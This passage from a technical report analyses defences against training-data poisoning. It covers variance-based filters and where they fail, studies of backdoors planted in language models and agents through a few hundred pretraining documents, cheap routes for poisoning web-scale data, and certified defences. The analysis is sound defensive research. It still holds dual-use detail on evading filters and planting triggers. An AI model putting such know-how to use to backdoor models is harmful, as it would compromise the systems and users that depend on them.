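The last layers have their own large coordinates, which *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) links to predicting frequent words. In these layers, a filter's top direction may reflect word frequency rather than poison.

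Clustered data is another difficulty. Anderson and Phillips built a clean dataset from three equal groups centred at (1, …, 1), (0, …, 0) and (−1, …, −1), each with variance 1, and put the poison at (2, …, 2). In 500 dimensions, the gaps between the groups raise the largest clean variance to about 334, so σ is about 18. The poison lies 45 units from the clean mean, within the attacker's allowance of 58 at ε = 10%. Iterative filtering and gradient descent on the weights got worse as the contamination rose. Anderson and Phillips suggest that these methods may have deleted one of the three clean groups entirely.

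### Heavy-tailed gradients

Sever and RandEigen assume that clean gradients have a limited variance. Much research on training algorithms assumes instead that gradient noise is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are so common that its variance may be infinite. *Open Problem* (2026) calls such noise ubiquitous in modern machine learning and assumes only that the average *p*-th power of its size is finite, for some *p* between 1 and 2.

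A finite dataset always has finite variance, but that variance may depend on how much data the defender has collected. If the tails were so heavy that only powers below 1.5 had finite averages, the measured variance would grow roughly as the cube root of the number of examples, so 1,000 times as much data would raise it tenfold. A variance limit measured on a small sample would then be too low for the full dataset. The smallest possible error would also scale as about ε^(1/3) instead of √ε. At ε = 1%, that is 0.22 instead of 0.1, before constant factors.

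*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) measured heavy tails while training nanoGPT, a small language model, on C4. The noise also grew in proportion to the gradient, so a value of σ from one stage of training may be wrong at another. This proportionality also helps the defender in one way. If σ is *c* times the length of the average gradient, a robust estimate is off by about c√ε times that length, and the step still points in roughly the right direction as long as c√ε is well below 1.

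These measurements don't show whether a filter's assumption holds. They compare averages over batches, while a filter on single examples depends on the spread of individual gradients, which may have heavier tails. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer, with batches of only four examples, but it records the total length of the error, which can be large even when the variance in each of a million directions is small.

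Heavy tails are plausible in language models because, as *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) points out, a few words are very common and most are rare. Suppose a word appears in one example out of 10,000 and some weights respond only to that word. The gradient for such a weight is zero in the other 9,999 examples, so its standard deviation is about a hundredth of the one non-zero value. The genuine example therefore lies about 100 standard deviations from the mean, which matches the allowance σ/√ε for an attacker who controls one example in 10,000.

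Heavy tails can also make robust estimators look better. Anderson and Phillips tested estimators on clean data from a *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has finite variance but produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve does. Filtering, entropy scoring and two other robust methods came closer to the true mean than the average of the clean points did, because a few extreme clean points distort that average. Discarding or down-weighting genuine points improved the estimate, but in a training set those points would have been real examples.

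### Examples from the same source

The theorems also assume that the clean points are independent draws from one distribution, as Deshmukh and colleagues state in their definition of a corrupted sample. Web pages from one site share templates, authors and topics, and some are copies of one another. Even curated datasets can contain duplicates. Malkani found 49 pairs of identical files among the skin images.

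A dataset with many copies has fewer independent points than its size suggests, which can raise the largest variance measured in any direction. For 100,000 independent Gaussian points in 1,000 dimensions, with a true variance of 1, the largest measured variance is about (1 + √0.01)² = 1.21. If the dataset instead has 1,000 different points copied 100 times each, the largest measured variance is about (1 + 1)² = 4. A filter that sets its threshold from the total number of points, copies included, would then delete clean data.

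A single document can have the same effect if the dataset contains enough copies of it. In 768 dimensions, an ordinary point lies about 28σ from the centre. In a dataset of a million examples, about 270 copies of an ordinary document, such as a software licence, would add 0.21σ² to the variance in that document's direction.

Filters may also succeed partly by detecting near-duplicate examples. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) describes attacks on code-completion models. When the researchers inspected the examples that spectral signatures ranked highest, they suspected that the method was finding near-duplicates rather than the cause of the backdoor. After they adjusted the attack, the method did slightly worse than deleting examples at random. Removing the top-ranked 2% of examples removed only 1.6% of the poison, and removing 80% of the poison meant discarding 86% of the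 dataset.

The central inequality and the resilience argument hold for any fixed set of points, even if the examples were not drawn independently. Independence matters for the sample-size results, which connect the clean points to the distribution behind them. A defender who only wants the average of the clean examples in one dataset doesn't need those results, but still needs a limit on how much those examples vary.

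Removing duplicates before filtering solves part of the problem. The defender could also average the vectors from each website and filter the averages, so that a site with 10,000 similar pages counts once. The contamination fraction would then be the attacker's share of sites, which could be higher than their share of pages if registering new sites is cheap. A small amount of poison on a large, otherwise clean site would barely change that site's average.

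### Checks a defender can run

A defender can start by checking the *spectrum*, the list of variances along the eigenvectors. For independent Gaussian data with variance 1, none of these should be much above (1 + √(d/n))². If a few are far larger, one value of σ doesn't describe the data well, and the defender can whiten the data, split it into clusters or choose a different layer. If one of 768 directions holds 9% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is about 109, compared with 768 for evenly spread variance. Reading examples at both ends of the top direction may show what it represents, although poison with a hidden trigger can look normal.

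The defender can also delete some points and see how far the mean moves. For a bell curve, deleting the top 5% along one direction moves the mean by 0.11 standard deviations. In the example with a subgroup of 5% at 6σ, the same deletion moves it by about 0.3σ. From the larger shift, the defender can tell that a small group strongly influences the mean, but can't tell whether that group is poison.

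Repeating the whole procedure tests whether the filter is stable. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 data with five different random seeds. The clustering part of its detector flagged 1,731 of the 50,000 images with one seed, 1,499 with another, and none with the other three. If the flagged examples change this much between seeds, most of them are probably not poison. The cap on deletions that helped entropy scoring can also warn of a bad threshold. If a filter would delete far more than the expected share of poison without the cap, its threshold is probably one that clean data can't meet.

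A small set of trusted examples helps most if the defender uses it to measure variance along one direction at a time. Estimating the largest variance over all directions takes many examples. In 768 dimensions, an estimate from even 77,000 clean Gaussian points is about 21% too high. The defender can instead find the suspicious direction in the full dataset and then measure the variance of the trusted examples along it. With 200 trusted Gaussian examples, that measurement is typically off by only about 10%. In the subgroup example, a result near σ² would suggest that the distant group is poison, and one near 2.7σ² would suggest that it is genuine.

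The trusted set must come from the same mix of sources as the clean data. A random sample of 200 examples would almost certainly include members of a genuine group that makes up 5% of the data. But if the group makes up only 0.07%, the sample has an 87% chance of containing none of its members, and the check would then wrongly flag the group as poison.

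## Poisons that the variance bound lets through

The variance assumption applies only to the clean data. The theorems let the attacker choose any points, up to a share ε of the data, so no poisoned example can violate their assumptions. If the clean data meets the variance bound, the estimated mean is as accurate as the theorems state, but the model may still learn what the attacker wanted. Poisoned examples can resemble clean ones closely enough to stay within the bound, or they can be so rare that they barely change the mean or the variance, wherever they lie.

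### Poison that passes for clean data

Koh and colleagues measured how much harm poison can do when it has to get past a filter. They trained linear classifiers to recognise spam among the Enron emails and to tell favourable from unfavourable IMDB film reviews. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the test error from 3% to 24% on the emails and from 12% to 29% on the reviews. The attacks could evade five kinds of filter.

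| Filter | What it discards |
|---|---|
| L2 | Examples far from the centroid of their class |
| Slab | Examples far from their centroid along the line joining the two centroids |
| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| SVD | Examples that lie largely outside the directions that hold most of the variation |
| Nearest neighbours | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

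The nearest-neighbour filter fails because the attacker can put many poisoned examples in the same place. Once six of them share a location, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so none looks isolated. Koh and colleagues prove that, for common linear classifiers with two classes, poison at two distinct points can do as much damage as poison spread over many. Adding 3% poison hardly moves the centroids, so the attacker can treat the limits of the L2 and slab filters as nearly fixed and look for the most harmful points inside them. Discarding examples with a high loss doesn't help much either, since poisoned examples can have a low loss under the model they have corrupted.

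The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which is more than most real attackers know. Unlike the filters in this report, none of the five filters above measures how much variance a group of examples adds together. The SVD filter does roughly the opposite of iterative filtering, because it treats the directions of largest variance as normal. A tight cluster far from the mean is easy for a variance filter to detect, and Sever, which applies one to gradients, limited the damage from these attacks. But Koh and colleagues designed the attacks to evade the five filters, not Sever, and they warn that testing a defence only against attacks that weren't designed to evade it can give a false sense of security.

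Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number instead of a class. Their attacker weighs damage against the risk of detection and does not know which defence is in use. The attacks got past the existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an unprotected one. The researchers say that methods such as Sever rely on assumptions that usually don't hold in practice when attackers try to avoid detection. Sever's theorem allows any poison, so the poison alone can't break its assumptions. More likely, the clean data fails the theorem's conditions, or the error bound is loose enough to permit the damage.

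They also argue that attackers will often prefer many slightly altered examples to a few extreme ones. Industrial sensors tend to come from a handful of suppliers and share the same vulnerabilities, so compromising another device costs little. A variance limit rewards this strategy:

| Contamination fraction ε | Distance of the poison | Variance added | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10σ | 0.99σ² | 0.1σ |
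| 4% | 5σ | 0.96σ² | 0.2σ |
| 16% | 2.5σ | 0.84σ² | 0.4σ |

Further down the table, each poisoned example looks more normal, the total variance falls slightly, and the mean moves four times as far. The researchers' defence, BayesClean, scores each example by how far it lies from the model's prediction, relative to the model's uncertainty about that prediction. It doesn't require the value of ε, and they report that it improves on earlier defences when the poison is stealthy and plentiful.

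Some attacks change only the labels. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of labels an attacker would have to change to make a linear classifier misclassify one chosen test example. For one handwritten 0, relabelling two of the thousands of training images as 4s was enough. Across all the test points they tried, the average was as low as 3% of the labels on some datasets. A filter that ignores labels cannot detect such an attack, because the inputs are unchanged. In the handwriting example, a filter that works class by class would have to detect two genuine 0s among the 4s.

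A filter can remove most of the poison and still miss the examples that make the attack work. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) examined 500 images that an attack had altered slightly to make a network misclassify one particular test image. When the network trained from scratch, only 8% of them, or about 40 images, were responsible for the attack's success, so deleting the other 460 would not have stopped it. The 40 were not the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, and deleting images by those criteria removed a larger share of the clean data than of the effective poison.

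Their isolation did set them apart. During training, their gradients moved away from those of their own class, each along a different path. Yang and colleagues therefore delete examples whose gradients have no close neighbours, and report that this greatly reduces the success of several attacks. A variance filter is bad at catching isolated points. Deshmukh and colleagues' cap leaves room for 0.21σ² of extra variance, and in a class of 5,000 images, a single image can lie 32σ from the mean before it adds that much in its direction. The tight clusters of Koh and colleagues would pass a test for isolation, but Yang and colleagues' method relies on the attacker being able to make only small changes to existing images, which makes such clusters hard to build.

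### A backdoor as an ordinary feature

A genuine subgroup can add exactly as much variance as a poisoned cluster. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no method can tell the two apart without further assumptions, whether or not it relies on variance. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The trained network then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hats worked as a backdoor even though every altered picture showed a cat and was correctly labelled.

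A classifier can have a backdoor even when nobody has altered its training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball", and adding antlers to an image makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to label it "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most known types of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

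The same training set could therefore come from an attacker who added hats or from photographers who liked cats in hats, and a method that looks only at the data has to treat the two cases alike. The lower limit of order σ√ε on the error of a robust mean comes from a similar pair of indistinguishable situations, but there the ambiguity causes only a bounded error, because an estimate between the two possible means is not far from either. A filter has no such middle option, because it must either keep or delete each hat picture, and the same picture is poison in one case and good data in the other.

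Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence against backdoors relies on a stated or unstated assumption about the data or the attack, and that each assumption can fail.

| What the defence assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's representations | Some attacks suppress the separation |
| The trigger is small or has a known form | A hat is neither |
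| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data | Poisoned examples with correct labels may improve it |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

Their own proposal is to assume that the backdoor is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples that have some feature, when k of its training examples also have it. The strength of the feature is then

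s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more such example. A working backdoor has to be strong at some value of k, since the model ignores the trigger when k is zero and follows it once all the poison is present. If some other feature were stronger, that feature would itself make a better backdoor, and the researchers see no reason why a defence should then single out the weaker one.

To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset. They used the results to estimate how much each training image affects the output on every other, then searched for groups of images that strongly support one another. They deleted the 10% of images that turned up most often in such groups. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained network on test images that carry the trigger, for four of their eight attacks. "Self-paced" is a defence by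 Jin and colleagues, based on the assumption that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve performance on clean data.

| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Self-paced | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poison | 20% | 31% | 20% | 86% | 85% |
| Wrong labels, 5% poison | 11% | 13% | not given | 85% | 84% |
| Correct labels, 5% poison | 42% | 86% | 51% | 86% | 85% |
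| Correct labels, simpler version, 10% poison | 52% | 72% | 52% | 71% | 85% |

The new method was the most consistent, though not the best in every case. Across all eight attacks, its accuracy on triggered images never fell below 83%, and its accuracy on ordinary images dropped by about one to three percentage points. The two filters based on robust statistics did badly against wrong labels, although both had removed similar backdoors in their designers' tests.

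The assumption initially failed in one of the eight settings. With 5% poison, half of the dataset already contained enough poisoned images to teach the backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem. The researchers found the cause by examining the images they had poisoned, but a defender would not know which images those were. The method would also delete 10% of a clean dataset, where the strongest feature is genuine. Few developers could afford to train 100,000 copies of a large model to inspect one dataset.

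### 250 documents among 100 million

Rare poison does not have to resemble clean data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

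Suppose a defender turns a corpus of 100 million documents into vectors, and 250 of the documents are poisoned. Then ε is 2.5 in a million, the attacker's allowance σ/√ε is about 630σ, and the poison can shift the mean by at most about 0.0016σ. If the vectors have 768 dimensions with equal variance in each, the ordinary sampling error of the mean is √(768/100,000,000), or about 0.0028σ, which is larger than any shift the attacker can cause. Even a defender who knew the clean mean exactly would learn almost nothing from it about whether the model will have a backdoor.

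The variance is no more useful for detecting the poison. A typical document in this example lies about 28σ from the centre. If all 250 poisoned documents lay at that distance in the same direction, they would add 0.002σ² to the variance in that direction, while random variation in the clean sample raises its largest measured variance by about 0.0055σ². To add 0.21σ², the poisoned documents would have to lie about 290σ from the centre, ten times as far as a typical document.

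Filtering within groups of similar documents would help only if the poisoned documents were concentrated in a few groups, and an attacker can avoid that by writing them on many subjects.

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor immediately after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Developers then train the model further on curated examples, and Souly and colleagues did not establish whether backdoors survive this. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), using a more dangerous behaviour, issuing a command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. When they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and used a piece of ordinary text as the trigger, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters,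 issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figures were 51.9% and 13.1% for models with 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. The models almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

The same study qualifies the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant. Using a rarer trigger that worked less well, the researchers cut the poison from 0.1% of the data to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, and the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4%. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents for a much stronger effect, so a complex behaviour that has to survive further training probably takes more poison than gibberish does. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run and is not precise. But 2,500 documents at this share still have an allowance of about 450σ, so a filter based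 on variance would be little more likely to find them than to find 250.

When an attacker wants to lower a model's quality in general, the damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with various shares of poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality followed a power law, roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the share of poison, and C and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

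Halder and colleagues show that if everything in the training problem varied smoothly with ε, the damage would normally grow as ε^2, because poison would move the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss near a smooth minimum rises with the square of the distance from it. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. They attribute this to heavy tails, and work out a simplified regression model in which the chance of a value above t is t^(−q). Limiting extreme values reduces the influence of poison but also discards information in rare genuine examples. With ample data, the best compromise gives damage of order ε^(2−2/q). This is the square of ε^(1−1/q), the smallest possible error for a robust mean when the q-th moment is bounded.

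If the number of dimensions instead grows in proportion to the sample size, the exponent is only q/(q + 2). For q = 4, cutting the share of poison a hundredfold reduces the damage about 22-fold, compared with 1,000-fold when data is ample. The researchers present the connection to real language models as a hypothesis. But in both versions, an attacker who wants general damage has to supply more poison as the dataset grows, so a bound that depends on ε is useful against such an attacker in a way it isn't against a backdoor.

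### How much of the web an attacker can reach

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which users download the pictures themselves. Some of the domains expire, and whoever buys one can decide what later users download. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets they examined, and at least 0.79% of the most vulnerable one.

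Wikipedia is open to a different attack because it publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. An edit made just before a copy is taken stays in that copy even if a moderator reverses it minutes later. According to Souly and colleagues, the same researchers estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models. Wikipedia's share varies by dataset, however, and is only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3.

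That last figure comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, who studied public comment sections as a way in. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages, and simulated the attack without posting anything. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the usual filters for language and quality. Multiplying these gives

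0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

of all pages. At this rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into a training set would mean attempting about 190,000 pages. The filters removed most pages with comments, but not because of the poison: pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

The next table sets these shares against the variance bound.

| Poison | Contamination fraction ε | Allowance σ/√ε | Mean shift σ√ε |
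|---|---|---|---|
| 250 of 100 million documents | 0.00025% | 632σ | 0.0016σ |
| Expired domains, $60 | 0.01% | 100σ | 0.01σ |
| Public comments | 0.13% | 28σ | 0.036σ |
| Expired domains, $1,000, most exposed dataset | 0.79% | 11σ | 0.089σ |

Even the largest of these shares moves the mean by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A filter would also have to catch nearly every poisoned document. If comments put poison into 0.13% of a corpus of 100 million documents, 130,000 documents would be poisoned, and a defender would have to remove 99.92% of them to leave no more than 100.

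Poisoned examples that reach the training set may not have a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor. The preference showed clearly after pretraining, but clean instruction tuning weakened it. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend with size. However, the studies tested very different behaviours, a general preference in Graf's and a response to a specific trigger in Hu's, and both trained models far smaller than current commercial ones.

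Some protection is possible without looking for outliers. Carlini and colleagues recommended that datasets publish a cryptographic fingerprint of every file so that users can reject any file that has changed since it was collected, and six of the ten datasets now do so. This check blocks replaced images however normal they look, but it also rejects files with harmless changes such as resizing. It cannot catch poison that was there from the start. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each command before the computer runs it.

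### Where the poisoned share can be large

Robust estimators have a better chance when the dataset is small, as fine-tuning sets often are, or when the attacker's share grows along with it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that a few tens of poisoned examples, often less than 1% of the data, frequently suffice in fine-tuning. The share still matters greatly to the defender, though, because it determines the allowance. An attacker who contributes 100 examples controls 9% of a set with 1,000 clean examples, where the allowance is 3.3σ, but only 0.1% of one with 100,000, where it is 32σ.

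It is less clear how an attacker would get into a fine-tuning set. Souly and colleagues point out that companies often buy such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied this less than attacks through the web. Other researchers have planted backdoors through preference data, in which people mark the better of two answers. If each hired worker supplies a fixed share of this data, a dishonest worker's share does not shrink as the dataset grows. The same is true of crowdsourced labels. Gupta and colleagues consider labels from external sources easy to manipulate because honest mistakes are common in them.

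Federated learning fits the theory most closely, because ε is the share of participants who are malicious. Compromised sensors are similar. In all these settings the attacker can move a plain average by a meaningful amount, so limiting that shift is worthwhile in itself. A backdoor whose examples resemble clean ones would still get through.

### Guarantees that count poisoned examples

Certified defences instead prove that a prediction would stay the same whatever the attacker did to a certain number of training examples. The simplest ones divide the training set into separate parts by a fixed rule, train a model on each part and let the models vote. An added example goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 600 of 1,000 models vote for "cat" and 300 for the runner-up, "dog". Each vote switched from "cat" to "dog" narrows the lead by two, so the answer is certain to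 remain "cat" unless the attacker adds at least 150 poisoned examples, the minimum needed for a tie.

This argument doesn't require limiting the variance, knowing σ, or finding the poison. It also suits attacks that depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset. Withstanding 250 poisoned examples requires a lead of more than 500 votes, and so at least 501 models. With a larger dataset, each of the 501 models has more data to learn from, and the guarantee still covers 250 poisoned examples. The variance bound, however, gives a fixed number of poisoned examples a larger allowance as the dataset grows.

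Partitioning lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data, about 0.2% with 501 models. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features a model needs appear in only a few training examples, and most parts would contain none of those examples. They report that the loss of accuracy is considerable and that partition methods can certify robustness against only very small numbers of poisoned examples.

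*Bagging* trains each model on a random sample of the training set instead of a fixed part. A small sample will often contain no poison. If 0.5% of the data is poisoned and each model trains on 100 random examples, about 61% of the models will train on clean data only. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends this approach to attackers who can change each example only slightly. The defender adds random noise to the sampled examples, which masks small changes. An *f-divergence* measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the noisy samples drawn from the clean dataset with those drawn from the poisoned one. If the two distributions are nearly the same, the models' votes must be too.

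The calculation is short for the simplest such measure, total variation. Let each poisoned image differ from the original by a distance of at most 1, and let the noise be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a sample with *s* poisoned images, the total variation is at most

2Φ(√s) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. This is 0 for a clean sample, 0.68 for one poisoned image and 0.84 for two. Averaging over the samples of 100 images gives 0.28. The attacker can therefore lower the winner's share of the vote by at most 28 percentage points and raise the runner-up's by as much, so a lead of 57 points is safe. Without noise, the defender has to assume that a single poisoned image corrupts the whole model, and the required lead is 79 points. Rose and Oprea also use sharper measures, which certify more.

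Their framework lets the defender set separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to each one, the changes to labels and the size of the trigger at test time. Earlier certificates handled only some combinations of these limits. When the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and an attacker could plant a backdoor in 2% of the training set, the framework certified correct answers for more than 45% of test images. An earlier method that added noise to the whole dataset certified none at that level.

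The permitted changes are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one black pixel white. When Rose and Oprea doubled the distance to 2, equivalent to changing four such pixels, the certificate on handwritten digits was hardly better than bagging alone. Label noise helped only when there were two classes. The experiments used small images, with 10,000 models for the handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

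Rose and Oprea also mention guarantees based on *differential privacy*, a way of training that limits how much any one example can affect the result. The limit weakens as the number of poisoned examples grows. If one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.01, then 250 examples can change it by a factor of up to 1.01²⁵⁰, or about 12. A backdoor that would otherwise fire once in a million attempts would still be rare, but one that would otherwise fire 10% of the time could become nearly certain to fire.

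Gupta and colleagues use partitions to assess a dataset rather than defend it. Finding the smallest number of label changes that could alter a given prediction is NP-complete, so no fast exact method is likely to exist. They therefore split the dataset into small parts, solve the problem exactly for each, and add up the results. The total can't exceed the true number, because any set of changes that works for the whole dataset must also work for each part. A loan applicant whose rejection depended on only a few labels could ask someone to check them.

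All these certificates are for classifiers that choose from a fixed set of labels. Language models write open-ended text, and hundreds of them trained on different data would seldom write the same sentence, so a vote may have no majority. Voting on narrower questions, such as whether to run a particular command, would avoid that problem, but withstanding 250 poisoned documents would still take at least 501 separately trained language models.
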